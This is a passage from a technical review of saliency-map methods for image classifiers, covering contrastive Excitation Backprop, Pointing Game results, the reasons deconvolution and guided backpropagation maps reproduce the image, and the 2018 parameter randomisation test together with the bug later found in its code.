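Because the calculation is linear, one can subtract just below the top layer and send the difference down in a single pass. One then sets any negative values in the map to zero.

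| | Logit A | Logit B |
|---|---|---|
| Winning probabilities of the three units, for the class | (0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) |
| The same for the dual unit | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Difference | (−1, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) |
| Map before truncation | (−0.33, 0.33) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Contrastive map | (0, 0.33) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The dual unit of A has weights (1, −2, −1), so all its probability goes to unit 1 and from there to the first pixel. Subtracting this removes the first pixel from A's map. The dual unit of B has weights (−1, −1, 2), and its only positive weight leads to unit 3, which is inactive, so it passes nothing down and B's map doesn't change. The cosine similarity between the two classes' maps falls from 0.99 to 0.32, which happens to be the same as for the gradient maps.

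B's dual map is empty because the network is so small. Normally the winning probabilities for the class and for its dual unit each sum to 1, so the difference between the two maps sums to zero, as it does for A before truncation. The contrastive map therefore keeps some positive values unless the two maps are identical.

Both the original method and Facebook's code create the contrast by reversing the signs of the chosen class's own weights. They don't use the weights of the other classes, although Facebook describes the contrast as setting one class against all the others. The method therefore subtracts the evidence against "elephant" from the elephant map, and this may differ from the evidence for "zebra".

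The contrast also does not restore the size of the negative weights. If unit 1's weight to A were −10 instead of −1, the dual unit of A would still send its whole probability to unit 1, and the contrastive map would still be (0, 0.33). Sixt and colleagues agree that the contrast increases class sensitivity, but argue that it does not fix the underlying problem.

### The Pointing Game

Zhang and colleagues measured how well their maps located objects with a test they called the Pointing Game. A saliency method receives an image and the name of an object category present in it. It scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on an object of that category, and a miss otherwise. They allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object to avoid penalising methods with very coarse maps. The score is the share of hits for each category, averaged over the categories.

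"Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" uses two sets of photographs. The PASCAL VOC07 test set has 4,952 images, with boxes around the objects. The MS COCO validation set has 40,137 images, with exact outlines of the objects. It covers 80 categories, and its images often show several at once. For each set, the paper also reports results on a difficult subset, where the named category fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

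Zhang and colleagues used CNN-S (an improved AlexNet), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet, and retrained only the output layer of each for the new categories.

The comparison included the gradient, LRP and class activation mapping (CAM), which sums the last convolutional feature maps, weighted by the class's output weights, and works only for certain architectures. It also included a method labelled "Deconv". This was guided backpropagation, the improved version by Springenberg and colleagues, so the results don't show how Zeiler and Fergus's own rule would have done. The table gives each method's accuracy on GoogLeNet, in per cent.

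| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Guided backpropagation ("Deconv") | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

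The contrastive version scored highest for every network on both sets, but the plain version did no better than the gradient overall. The plain version and the gradient were about level with GoogLeNet. With CNN-S the gradient was clearly ahead, scoring 59.8% on the difficult VOC07 images against 52.9% for the plain version, and even the contrastive version beat the gradient by only two points on those images. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from the contrast, which adds about 12 points on the difficult VOC07 images for both GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

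LRP scored lower even though one of its settings is the same rule. This may be because LRP has other settings, and because its maps went down to the pixels (with a slight blur added afterwards), while Excitation Backprop stopped at an intermediate layer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the contrast on the other methods, using GoogLeNet and the difficult VOC07 images. It raised guided backpropagation's accuracy from 49.4% to 67.7%, well above that of plain Excitation Backprop. The contrast is useless for the gradient, because negating the output weights only flips the gradient's sign, so the two maps of absolute values cancel. CAM stayed at 61.9% because its dual map is the original with the sign reversed.

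Contrastive Excitation Backprop also depends on the normalisation. Removing the division in step 3 lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 41.6%, about the level of pointing at the centre. Rescaling the two finished maps to the same total before subtracting brought it back up only to 58.1%. This supports making the shares add up to 1 at every layer, at least for locating objects.

Zhang and colleagues also computed maps at GoogLeNet's last convolutional stage, where the grid is only 7 positions wide in its shorter dimension. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave no meaningful maps there, while contrastive Excitation Backprop lost only a little accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explained that their method, unlike the other two, multiplies the signal by that layer's activations. The maps may therefore get their spatial information from the activations, which show where the network has detected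 something, whichever class the user asks about.

### Whole objects and phrases

The contrast improved accuracy at pointing to objects but reduced it at drawing boxes around them. On about 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Zhang and colleagues thresholded each map and drew the tightest box around what remained. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. Plain Excitation Backprop had an error of 38.7%, against 41.6% for both the gradient and guided backpropagation. The contrastive version had an error of 57.0%, because it usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object.

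*STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) returned to a stricter competition, closer to the original Selective Tuning model. The negative contributions to a unit help decide how many of the strongest positive ones survive, and most units get no signal. With GoogLeNet its error was 38.6%, practically the same as for plain Excitation Backprop. Two quite different ways of choosing the winners produced about equally good boxes, which suggests that a box test is not very sensitive to the details of a backward rule.

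Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their maps could match phrases to parts of a picture. They trained GoogLeNet on about 6 million stock photographs to predict some 18,000 user-supplied tags. They ran the test on Flickr30k Entities, a dataset in which people have linked the noun phrases in image captions to boxes in the images. For each phrase, they averaged the maps of its words and used the result to rank 500 candidate regions.

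The contrastive version ranked the correct region in its top five for 54.3% of phrases, compared with 52.7% for the plain version and 49.6% for the gradient. A competing method trained on the linked phrases reached 50.3%, though with different candidate regions. When Zhang and colleagues used that method's candidates, the contrastive version scored 49.9%, a strong result for a classifier trained without bounding boxes. The contrast again helped most with small regions, where the correct one ranked first in 21.2% of cases, compared with 15.0% without it.

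### Finding the object and explaining the network

The Pointing Game provides evidence that contrastive maps depend on the class. The difficult images always contain another category, and a map that did not depend on the class would often point to it by mistake. Only the output layer had been retrained, so the link between the network's features and the new categories lies in that layer's weights. The contrast changes how the signal passes through this layer, and accuracy rose sharply as a result.

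The plain version's scores are harder to interpret. It scored almost 18 points higher than always choosing the centre of the image on the difficult VOC07 images, but a map that highlighted any conspicuous object, regardless of the class, might also beat that baseline. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with the map for a wrong class or for a network with a random output layer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the accuracy came from the class and how much from the activations.

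Such scores have a more basic weakness as a test of explanations. The Pointing Game checks a map against the region where people marked the object, but the network may have found its evidence elsewhere. If a classifier recognises gazelles by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass and is scored as a miss. A map that always highlighted the animal would score perfectly, even though it would hide the classifier's reliance on grass.

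Zhang and colleagues reported two such cases. Their map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, and their map for "skis" highlighted the ski poles. They listed both as typical failures and explained that these objects often occur together, so the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the companion object. If the network does recognise sinks by their faucets, the map correctly showed what the network used, even though it missed the sink. The score can't distinguish such a map from one that misrepresents the network.

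The test also supplies the true category, whether or not the network would have recognised it. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage because it separates the quality of the map from the accuracy of the classifier. That makes sense for locating objects, but when the network has missed the object, a map that points to it may be poor evidence of what the network did.

Elsewhere they did use their maps to interpret a network. In a picture of two adults and a child, the tag classifier's map for "father" concentrated mostly on the child, and they inferred that the classifier may rely on a child being present to identify a father. That is plausible, and one could test it by covering the child and seeing whether the score for "father" falls. The doctoral thesis *Rethinking Feature Attribution* extends this approach by using the network to generate features that force a chosen output,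 so the experimenter knows in advance what a correct map should show.

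## Signs that deconvolution maps show the image and not the decision, 2016 to 2018

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi examined what a deconvolution map mainly depends on. The backward pass has two inputs, the unit it starts from and the information stored during the forward pass (the pooling switches and, under some rules, the forward mask). Zeiler and Fergus had chosen photographs that strongly excited the unit they were studying, so each photograph already showed what excites that unit. A backward pass that did little more than copy the photograph would still have produced a convincing picture.

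### One photograph, several starting points

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the stored switches and masks fixed, and changed only where the backward signal started. They started it from the most active unit in a layer, then from another unit chosen at random, and then from a random non-negative mixture of all the layer's units. The maps barely differed, especially when the signal started from the logits. This held for deconvolution, the gradient, and a rule they named DeSaliNet, which combines the forward mask with the backward ReLU much as guided backpropagation does. They concluded that such maps are poor at characterising individual units, which deconvolution was meant to do.

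They also identified what makes the images sharp by testing each of four ways of treating the ReLU with each of two ways of unpooling. The edges of the object, a fossil trilobite, appeared only with the backward ReLU. With the forward mask as well, the edges stayed recognisable even when unpooling ignored the switches and put every value at the centre of its block.

The stored information contained much of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained separate networks to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output together with the switches, the masks or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone, and using both lowered it by a further 15%. They compare this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Phase records each wave's position, and the edges of the original image survive if the phase is kept and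 each wave's strength is replaced with a random number. Switches likewise record where a filter responded but not how strongly.

They quantified this with a segmentation test on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the main object. They passed each saliency map to GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background. As a baseline, they replaced every map with the same fixed blob. The table shows the results for AlexNet in per cent, where overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true objects divided by the total area they cover together.

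| Map given to GrabCut | Pixels classified correctly | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| DeSaliNet | 82.3 | 55.6 |
| Deconvolution | 75.9 | 48.3 |
| Fixed blob | 79.0 | 46.3 |

Deconvolution did about as well as the blob, a map that ignores the photograph, beating it by two points on one measure and losing by three on the other. Its maps were nearly uniform over the image, whereas those from the other two rules favoured the foreground. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this difference to the forward mask, which the other two rules use and deconvolution doesn't. Even with those two rules, the foreground object stood out whichever class the backward pass started from.

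### Destroying the highlighted regions

Deconvolution had done better in an earlier comparison. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested saliency maps by damaging the image. They divided it into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the blocks by their scores in the map, and replaced them one after another with random pixels, starting from the top. If the map has found the evidence for the class, the class's score f should fall quickly. Their measure is the average fall over L steps,

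1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

where x₀ is the intact image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, and k runs from 0 to L. They went as far as 100 blocks, about 16% of the image, and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three datasets, one of objects and two of scenes.

LRP ranked first on all three datasets, deconvolution second and the gradient last. Deconvolution was clearly better than replacing blocks in random order, but the gradient did worse than random order on one of the scene datasets. The LRP settings included one with α = 2 and β = −1, which keeps negative contributions, but not the z+-rule, so LRP's result doesn't apply to Excitation Backprop.

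This result is compatible with what Mahendran and Vedaldi found. Samek and colleagues computed maps only for the class that the network had predicted. Photographs usually have more detail on the object than on the background, so a map that traced this detail regardless of class would cause the object's pixels to be replaced with random ones early, and would beat random order.

In the same paper, Samek and colleagues trained a network without pooling on handwritten digits and computed maps for several images of a 3. The LRP maps followed each digit, even when it was slightly rotated. Because the network had no pooling switches, the deconvolution map was the same for every image. They added that the backward ReLU discards evidence against a class, so a deconvolution map can't show that the gap in the upper left of a 3 counts against its being a 9.

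### A linear model with a distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, objected that these methods go wrong even on a linear model. Their example is an image with two pixels. The quantity to predict, y, appears only in the first pixel, but a random distractor ε is added to both, so the pixels are (y + ε, ε). The model recovers y by subtracting the second pixel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1).

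On a linear model, deconvolution and guided backpropagation both reduce to the gradient, so all three return the weights, (1, −1). The two pixels get scores of equal size, although the second does not depend on y. If the distractor instead pushed the two pixels in opposite directions, the weights would become (1, 1) and the maps would change, even though the signal would still be only in the first pixel.

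The weight vector (1, −1) correctly describes how the model computes its output. It is wrong only as an answer to Zeiler and Fergus's question of which input pattern caused the activation. Sixt and colleagues summarise the objection as one about noise, but it applies only if the noise is structured. When the noise on each pixel is independent, the best weights point in the direction of the signal. Kindermans and colleagues therefore checked units in VGG-16 and found that a direction learned from data captured more of the relevant information than the weight vector did, which suggests that structured noise does occur in real networks.

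Deconvolution and the gradient are identical on a linear model, so a linear model can't explain why they look so different in a real network. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) made this point in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* and used a small network with ReLUs instead.

### Why a random network gives back the image

Their network has an input image, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a dense layer that outputs the logits. It has had no training. Every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation c. If wᵢ is the i-th filter, yⱼ the j-th patch of the image and Vᵢⱼₖ the weight from that filter's response at that patch to class k, then the logit is

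fₖ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ · max(0, wᵢ · yⱼ)

Lemma 1 of the paper writes the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation as one formula:

sₖ(x) = (1/Z) · Σⱼ Dⱼᵀ Σᵢ h(Vᵢⱼₖ) · w̃ᵢⱼ

For each patch, the inner sum adds up the filters, each multiplied by an output weight. Dⱼᵀ puts the result back at the patch's position in the image, and Z rescales the whole map. The rules differ only in the two factors inside the sum.

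| Rule | Output weights, h(V) | Filters, w̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All, with their signs | Only those active on the patch |
| Deconvolution | Positive ones only | All |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive ones only | Only those active on the patch |

The lemma is exact because it just writes out the three backward passes for this network. The conclusions drawn from it depend on averaging over many filters.

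Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (2, 1), and eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions. Four of them are active on the patch: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). Under guided backpropagation with equal positive output weights, the map is the sum of these four, (2.41, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the patch. The active filters all point within 90 degrees of the patch, and their components perpendicular to it largely cancel, so their sum points almost exactly along it. Deconvolution sums all eight filters, which gives (0, 0). The gradient uses only the active four, but about half of its output weights are negative, so over many filters its sum has no preferred direction.

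With Gaussian weights the same reasoning gives a formula. The positive part of an output weight averages c/√(2π). A filter that counts only when it is active averages c/√(2π) times the patch divided by its length. As the two are independent, each filter adds on average

(c²/2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

to the guided backpropagation map. The class k has dropped out. Under the gradient the output-weight factor averages zero, and under deconvolution the filter factor does.

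According to Theorem 1 of the paper, guided backpropagation with enough filters approximately returns the input image, whatever the class. The averaging step can be made as accurate as desired by adding filters. Reassembling the patches is rougher, because Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length and ignore the borders of the image. In a real photograph, some patches are much darker than others, and dividing each by its own length would even out these differences. The argument therefore supports recovery of the image's local patterns better than recovery of the image itself. Leon Sixt, who published his own analysis of such methods two years later, found an error in the proof, and Nie and colleagues thank him in the corrected paper.

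Theorem 2 states that the gradient and deconvolution maps are approximately Gaussian noise. The gradient's noise still depends slightly on the image, but this dependence becomes negligible when the image is large. The proof mistakenly gives the mean square of the positive part of an output weight as c² instead of c²/2, but this affects only the scale, which Z removes.

The number of filters needed for a given error ε grows roughly as p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, p is 27, so an error of 0.1 requires at most a few thousand filters. For a dense layer on a 224 × 224 colour image, p is 150,528, so the same error requires about 15 million units. This is why Nie and colleagues name local connections, alongside the backward ReLU, as a main cause of the clear pictures.

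Their experiments support this. They ran a photograph of a tabby cat through a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels. Guided backpropagation produced an image of the cat, and the other two rules produced noise. In a random network with a dense hidden layer of 4,096 units, all three rules produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and the picture reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, guided backpropagation gave a poorer image in the dense network than in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

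### What max-pooling adds

The theory so far makes deconvolution look useless but harmless. Adding a max-pooling layer between the ReLUs and the dense layer changes this. The ReLU has set every inactive response to zero, so any active response in a block is larger than the inactive ones. The switches therefore tend to send the signal to active units, as the forward mask does in guided backpropagation.

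Nie and colleagues treat "chosen by pooling" and "active" as the same thing. This makes the deconvolution formula the same as the one for guided backpropagation, so Theorem 1 also applies to deconvolution.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. A block may hold several active units, of which pooling selects only one, or none, in which case pooling selects an inactive one. Neither case is rare. If each unit in a 2 × 2 block were active with probability one half, independently of the others, the block would have two active units on average, and one block in sixteen would have none. Adding more filters doesn't remove this error, so deconvolution never recovers the image perfectly, which Nie and colleagues suggest may explain the odd texture in its maps. The argument should still hold when the two conditions don't coincide, however, because a filter selected by pooling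 usually responds positively to the patch, so the sum over the selected filters should lean towards the patch.

Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random three-layer network and changed nothing else. As predicted, the deconvolution map went from noise to a recognisable cat, while the gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same. This dependence on pooling also explains why Springenberg and colleagues found in 2014 that deconvolution failed in the higher layers of a network without pooling.

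### Deeper random networks

In a deep network, the signal passes through many layers before it reaches the first set of filters. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, this signal still looks like a set of independent Gaussian values with mean zero if the network is random. If so, the upper layers only replace the output weights V with new random numbers, and the analysis of the small network also applies to the deep one.

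The derivation makes more assumptions than the one for the small network. It treats the forward mask as independent of any single weight, because each unit has so many inputs that one has little effect. It also treats sums of many terms as Gaussian, and uncorrelated values as independent. Each assumption is reasonable for one wide layer, but the paper gives no bound on how the errors build up over sixteen layers.

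Nie and colleagues then ran the three rules on an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. The gradient produced noise, while guided backpropagation and deconvolution both reproduced the cat in fine detail. A 50-layer residual network gave similar results, except for a grid-like texture that they tentatively attributed to its skip connections.

In a network with max-pooling, deconvolution gives non-random heatmaps even when the classifier is random. Samek and colleagues had assumed in 2015 that a random classifier gives random heatmaps.

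Much of a photograph survives in an untrained network. He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, measured this by training a second network to rebuild the image from a layer of VGG-16. (They call the second network "deconvolutional", but it is a trained decoder and not Zeiler and Fergus's method.) The rebuilt images were closer to the originals when VGG-16 had random weights than when it had trained ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. They infer that training makes the network discard what it doesn't need for classification.

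### Trained networks

The argument is even less rigorous for trained networks, because their weights are no longer independent Gaussian draws. Nie and colleagues make two points about these networks.

After training, the convolutional filters no longer point in all directions. If they all lie within a narrow cone, some image patches get a negative response from every filter. These patches activate nothing, so guided backpropagation leaves them out of the map. Training can therefore remove parts of the image from the map, and it removes the same parts for every class.

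The other concerns the dense layers. The map for a class is a weighted average of separate maps, one for each unit of the first dense layer, and the class affects only the weights. Nie and colleagues assume that the separate maps are all roughly alike, so that any weighted average gives roughly the same picture whatever the class. They plot the incoming weights of two of these units, picked at random, which is weak evidence for a layer of 4,096. For trained networks, the theory therefore offers a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for class insensitivity comes from the experiments. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a more general explanation that also covers other modified backward passes.

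The largest of these experiments used 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random, computed a map for each class, and measured the Euclidean distance between the two maps. In both the trained VGG-16 and one with random weights, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. In the trained network, deconvolution maps differed slightly more between classes than guided backpropagation maps did.

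The small distances are more informative than the large ones. A large distance shows only that a map changes with the class, and two patches of noise are also far apart. The gradient's distance was large even in the random network, where the classes have no meaning.

Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi among those who had already found the gradient to be very sensitive to the class, but Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported that the gradient map, too, hardly changed with the chosen unit. The two findings may be compatible, because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye. A grainy map can keep its bright area in the same place while its pixel values change completely, and a distance measure would detect that change.

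Nie and colleagues also perturbed a picture of a panda slightly so that the trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, although a person would still see the same panda. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. They take this as further evidence that the gradient follows the decision and the other two follow the image. The result is good evidence that deconvolution and guided backpropagation follow the image, though it is a single example. The claim about the gradient is less secure, because Smilkov and colleagues had found that gradients also fluctuate when the predicted class stays the same.

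Training still affects the maps. VGG-16 with random weights reproduced the whole photograph, including both the cat and the background, whereas parts of the background were missing with the trained network. Nie and colleagues also compared guided backpropagation in the trained network with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The two pictures looked very similar, but guided backpropagation omitted some of the background, while the edge detector marked edges everywhere.

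To find out which layers do this filtering, they tested guided backpropagation on VGG-16 networks that had only some of their trained weights. They did not run this experiment on deconvolution, so the results apply to it only by analogy. In one series, they loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left all later layers random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background disappeared. Once the trained weights reached the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network, even though two convolutional layers and all three dense layers were still random.

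In the other series, they randomised a single layer and kept the rest trained. Randomising the first layer blurred the map. When they randomised a layer in the third block, the map stayed sharp but much of the background reappeared. When they randomised one in the fifth block, the map stayed sharp and free of background. Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a systematic test in the same year.

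The paper's abstract describes image recovery as "unrelated to the network decisions", which is stronger than these results support. The convolutional layers determine which patches survive in the map, and the classification also depends on those layers. A user can therefore learn something about what the trained filters respond to from a missing patch of background, but very little about why the network classified the image as "tabby". The map would look nearly the same for another class, or if the weights in the dense layers that produce the classification were replaced with random numbers.

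## The parameter randomisation test of 2018

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, proposed a randomisation test for any saliency method, whereas Nie and colleagues had studied only three backward rules. Researchers now often call Adebayo's test the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes it as highly recognised in the field.

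### What a pass and a fail imply

If a map stays the same when random numbers replace the weights, it can't contain any information about what the network has learned, so it can't help anyone debug the network. Adebayo and colleagues state more generally that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't alter its maps. A method is unsuitable for any task that requires its maps to reflect one of those changes.

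The small network with pixels (2, 1) gives an example of such an invariance. Suppose a random draw replaces A's output weights (−1, 2, 1) with (−4, 1, −1). The logit of A falls from 5 to −1, so the network now predicts B. The gradient map for A changes from (1, 3) to (−3, 5), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.65. The guided backpropagation map goes from (2, 2) to (1, 1), which is the same picture after rescaling, so someone looking only at that map could not tell that the prediction had changed. One draw on one image is weak evidence, however, because a different draw, such as (1, 1, 0), would have changed the guided map as well, to (2, 0).

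Failing the test rules a method out only for tasks that need the weights the experimenter replaced. If a map stays the same when the output layer gets new weights, it does not depend on that layer's weights, but it may still depend heavily on the first filters. Adebayo and colleagues allow that even a map independent of all weights could give a user information about the architecture, since untrained convolutional networks already produce non-trivial representations of images. They would use such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

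A pass implies much less, because it shows only that the map changes. A method that swaps the two entries of the small network's gradient map, so that A gets (3, 1) instead of (1, 3), passes whenever the gradient does, although it credits each pixel with the other's influence. A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues made the same point, writing that the test can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones. Adebayo and colleagues call their tests "sanity checks" to run before using a method, and hoped that readers would take the paper as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Many readers have taken it as a verdict anyway, and the abstract encourages this by calling methods that fail "inadequate" for debugging a model or finding outliers in the data.

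### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in three ways.

- Full randomisation replaces all the weights at once, so it compares a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture.
- Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down, leaving each layer random as it moves on to the next. Its last step is the same as full randomisation.
- Independent randomisation replaces one layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

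The main experiment used Inception v3, a widely distributed ImageNet classifier with a top-five accuracy of 93.9% on test images. Its layers are grouped into blocks, many of which contain filters of several sizes in parallel. The cascade had 17 steps, starting with the output layer, then moving through eleven of these mixed blocks and five single convolutional layers. At each step, Adebayo and colleagues reset the filter weights, biases and batch normalisation variables.

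They also randomised two small networks layer by layer, a convolutional one and one with only dense layers. The training data were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and a dense layer of 1,024 units. It reached 99.2% test accuracy, and the dense network reached 98.7%.

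The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. For the small convolutional network, the distribution had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Repeating the tests with a uniform distribution gave the same results.

Because the cascade randomises weights from the top layer down, each layer keeps the trained network's activations, forward mask and pooling switches until the cascade reaches it. A map that takes most of its detail from the lower layers can therefore change little over many steps, and only the last few steps can show whether it depends on the early filters.

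### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Adebayo and colleagues wanted to replace the habit of judging maps by eye, so they scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1 and compared the maps using four measures.

Two of these are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the values in a map and compares only the order in which the two maps rank the pixels. For n pixels without ties it is

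1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps. One version keeps the signs of the values and the other takes absolute values first. The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose a map of four pixels is (4, −3, 2, −1) before randomisation and (4, 3, −2, −1) afterwards. The sizes haven't changed, so the correlation with absolute values is 1. With signs, the second and third pixels have swapped places in the ranking, the sum of d² is 8, and the correlation is only 0.2.

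The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps in small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and averages the results. For one window it is

(2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean values of the two maps in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c and d small constants that prevent division by zero. The factors with μ compare brightness and those with σ compare the pattern. Identical windows score 1. So do two windows that are both blank, which means that maps with large empty areas can get a high score without agreeing on anything else.

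The last measure uses histograms of gradients (HOG). "Gradient" here means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the derivative of a logit. For each cell of 16 × 16 pixels, a histogram records how strongly brightness changes in each direction. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the histograms of the two maps, so it depends mainly on whether edges run the same way in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet, because both measures suit natural photographs better than digits on a black background.

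Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the measures by comparing saliency maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with masks of random numbers. For the gradient, all four averages were within 0.002 of zero. Two random masks also scored close to zero against each other, apart from a HOG similarity of 0.078 when the numbers came from a uniform distribution. A clearly positive score is therefore not due to chance. But the calibration establishes only the low end of the scale. To interpret a score of, say, 0.6, one would also need to know the score for two maps that have nothing in common except that both trace the outlines of the same photograph. The test also has no pass mark, and Adebayo and colleagues drew their conclusions from the pictures and the curves.

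### What changed and what did not

The paper's main figure shows the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, at each of the 17 steps. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed as the randomisation moved down the network, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Grad-CAM is a generalisation of CAM. It weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

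However, the SSIM results don't support the conclusion that Grad-CAM passed. Its SSIM curve for Inception v3 was at the top of the plot, together with those of the methods that failed. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are coarse grids enlarged to the size of the image, so most 5-pixel windows are nearly flat before and after randomisation.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were the two methods that failed the test. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel. According to the paper, neither method's maps changed at any point in the cascade, on any network or dataset, and both methods' maps stayed almost the same whichever single layer was randomised. The claim about guided backpropagation is broader than Nie and colleagues' finding in VGG-16, where new weights in the earlier layers did change the map.

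Adebayo and colleagues also trained Inception v4, a later network of the same family, to estimate a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones, using data from a Radiological Society of North America challenge. They computed a guided backpropagation map for one radiograph with the trained network, and another with every weight random. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could have been reassured by anatomy that also appeared in the untrained network's map.

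Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The first multiplies the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel. For A in the small network this gives (2 · 1, 1 · 3) = (2, 3), which adds up to the logit of 5. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the actual one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Under the cascade, the maps from both methods still looked like the photograph, with the outline of the bird visible after several blocks were random. The rank correlation also stayed high when it was computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, and on Inception v3 the curves for these two methods coincided with the curve for the plain gradient.

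This split occurs because the input is a factor in every such map, so a black pixel with value 0 scores 0 whatever the gradient is. To see how far this effect goes, Adebayo and colleagues removed the network and multiplied ImageNet photographs by two different sets of random numbers. The products remained similar because the photograph dominated both. A reviewer had objected that the effect belongs mostly to images like MNIST digits, where large areas are exactly zero, and that black has no special meaning in a natural photograph. The ImageNet experiment answers part of this, but the objection to treating black as "nothing" still stands.

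A user who displays such a map in shades of grey would therefore see a likeness. Using separate colours for positive and negative values would disrupt it. Measures that ignore sign capture this likeness accurately, but they do not show whether the gradient, the part of the map that comes from the network, has been preserved.

### The bug in the guided backpropagation code

The broad claim about guided backpropagation was based on faulty code. One reviewer nearly found the fault before publication, asking whether the implementation was correct and noting that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked the same, "pixel for pixel", as the guided backpropagation maps beside them. In one example, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a weight of zero. Multiplying by zero should have left that corner of the Guided Grad-CAM map empty, but it did not.

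Two years later, Sixt and colleagues ran the same test on guided backpropagation and got different maps. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the 2018 implementation, which had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the cascade reached the early layers.

The last step of the backward pass multiplies the signal by the first layer's filters, so new filters should change at least the details of the map. In the small network, changing unit 2's pixel weights from (1, 1) to (1, −0.5) leaves the unit active but changes the guided map for A from (2, 2) to (2, −1). The image-recovery theory of Nie and colleagues predicts that a wide convolutional network still gives a recognisable picture when untrained. That would make the maps before and after randomisation similar, but the paper reports no change at all.

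The result for the later layers still holds. Using their own code, Sixt and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation maps stay the same when the last layer of VGG-16 is random. That layer produces the logits, so the method fails the test in the sense that matters most for explaining a classification. The radiograph is harder to assess because every layer of that network was random, including the early ones that the bug affected. If the same code produced those maps, they may be more alike than they should be.

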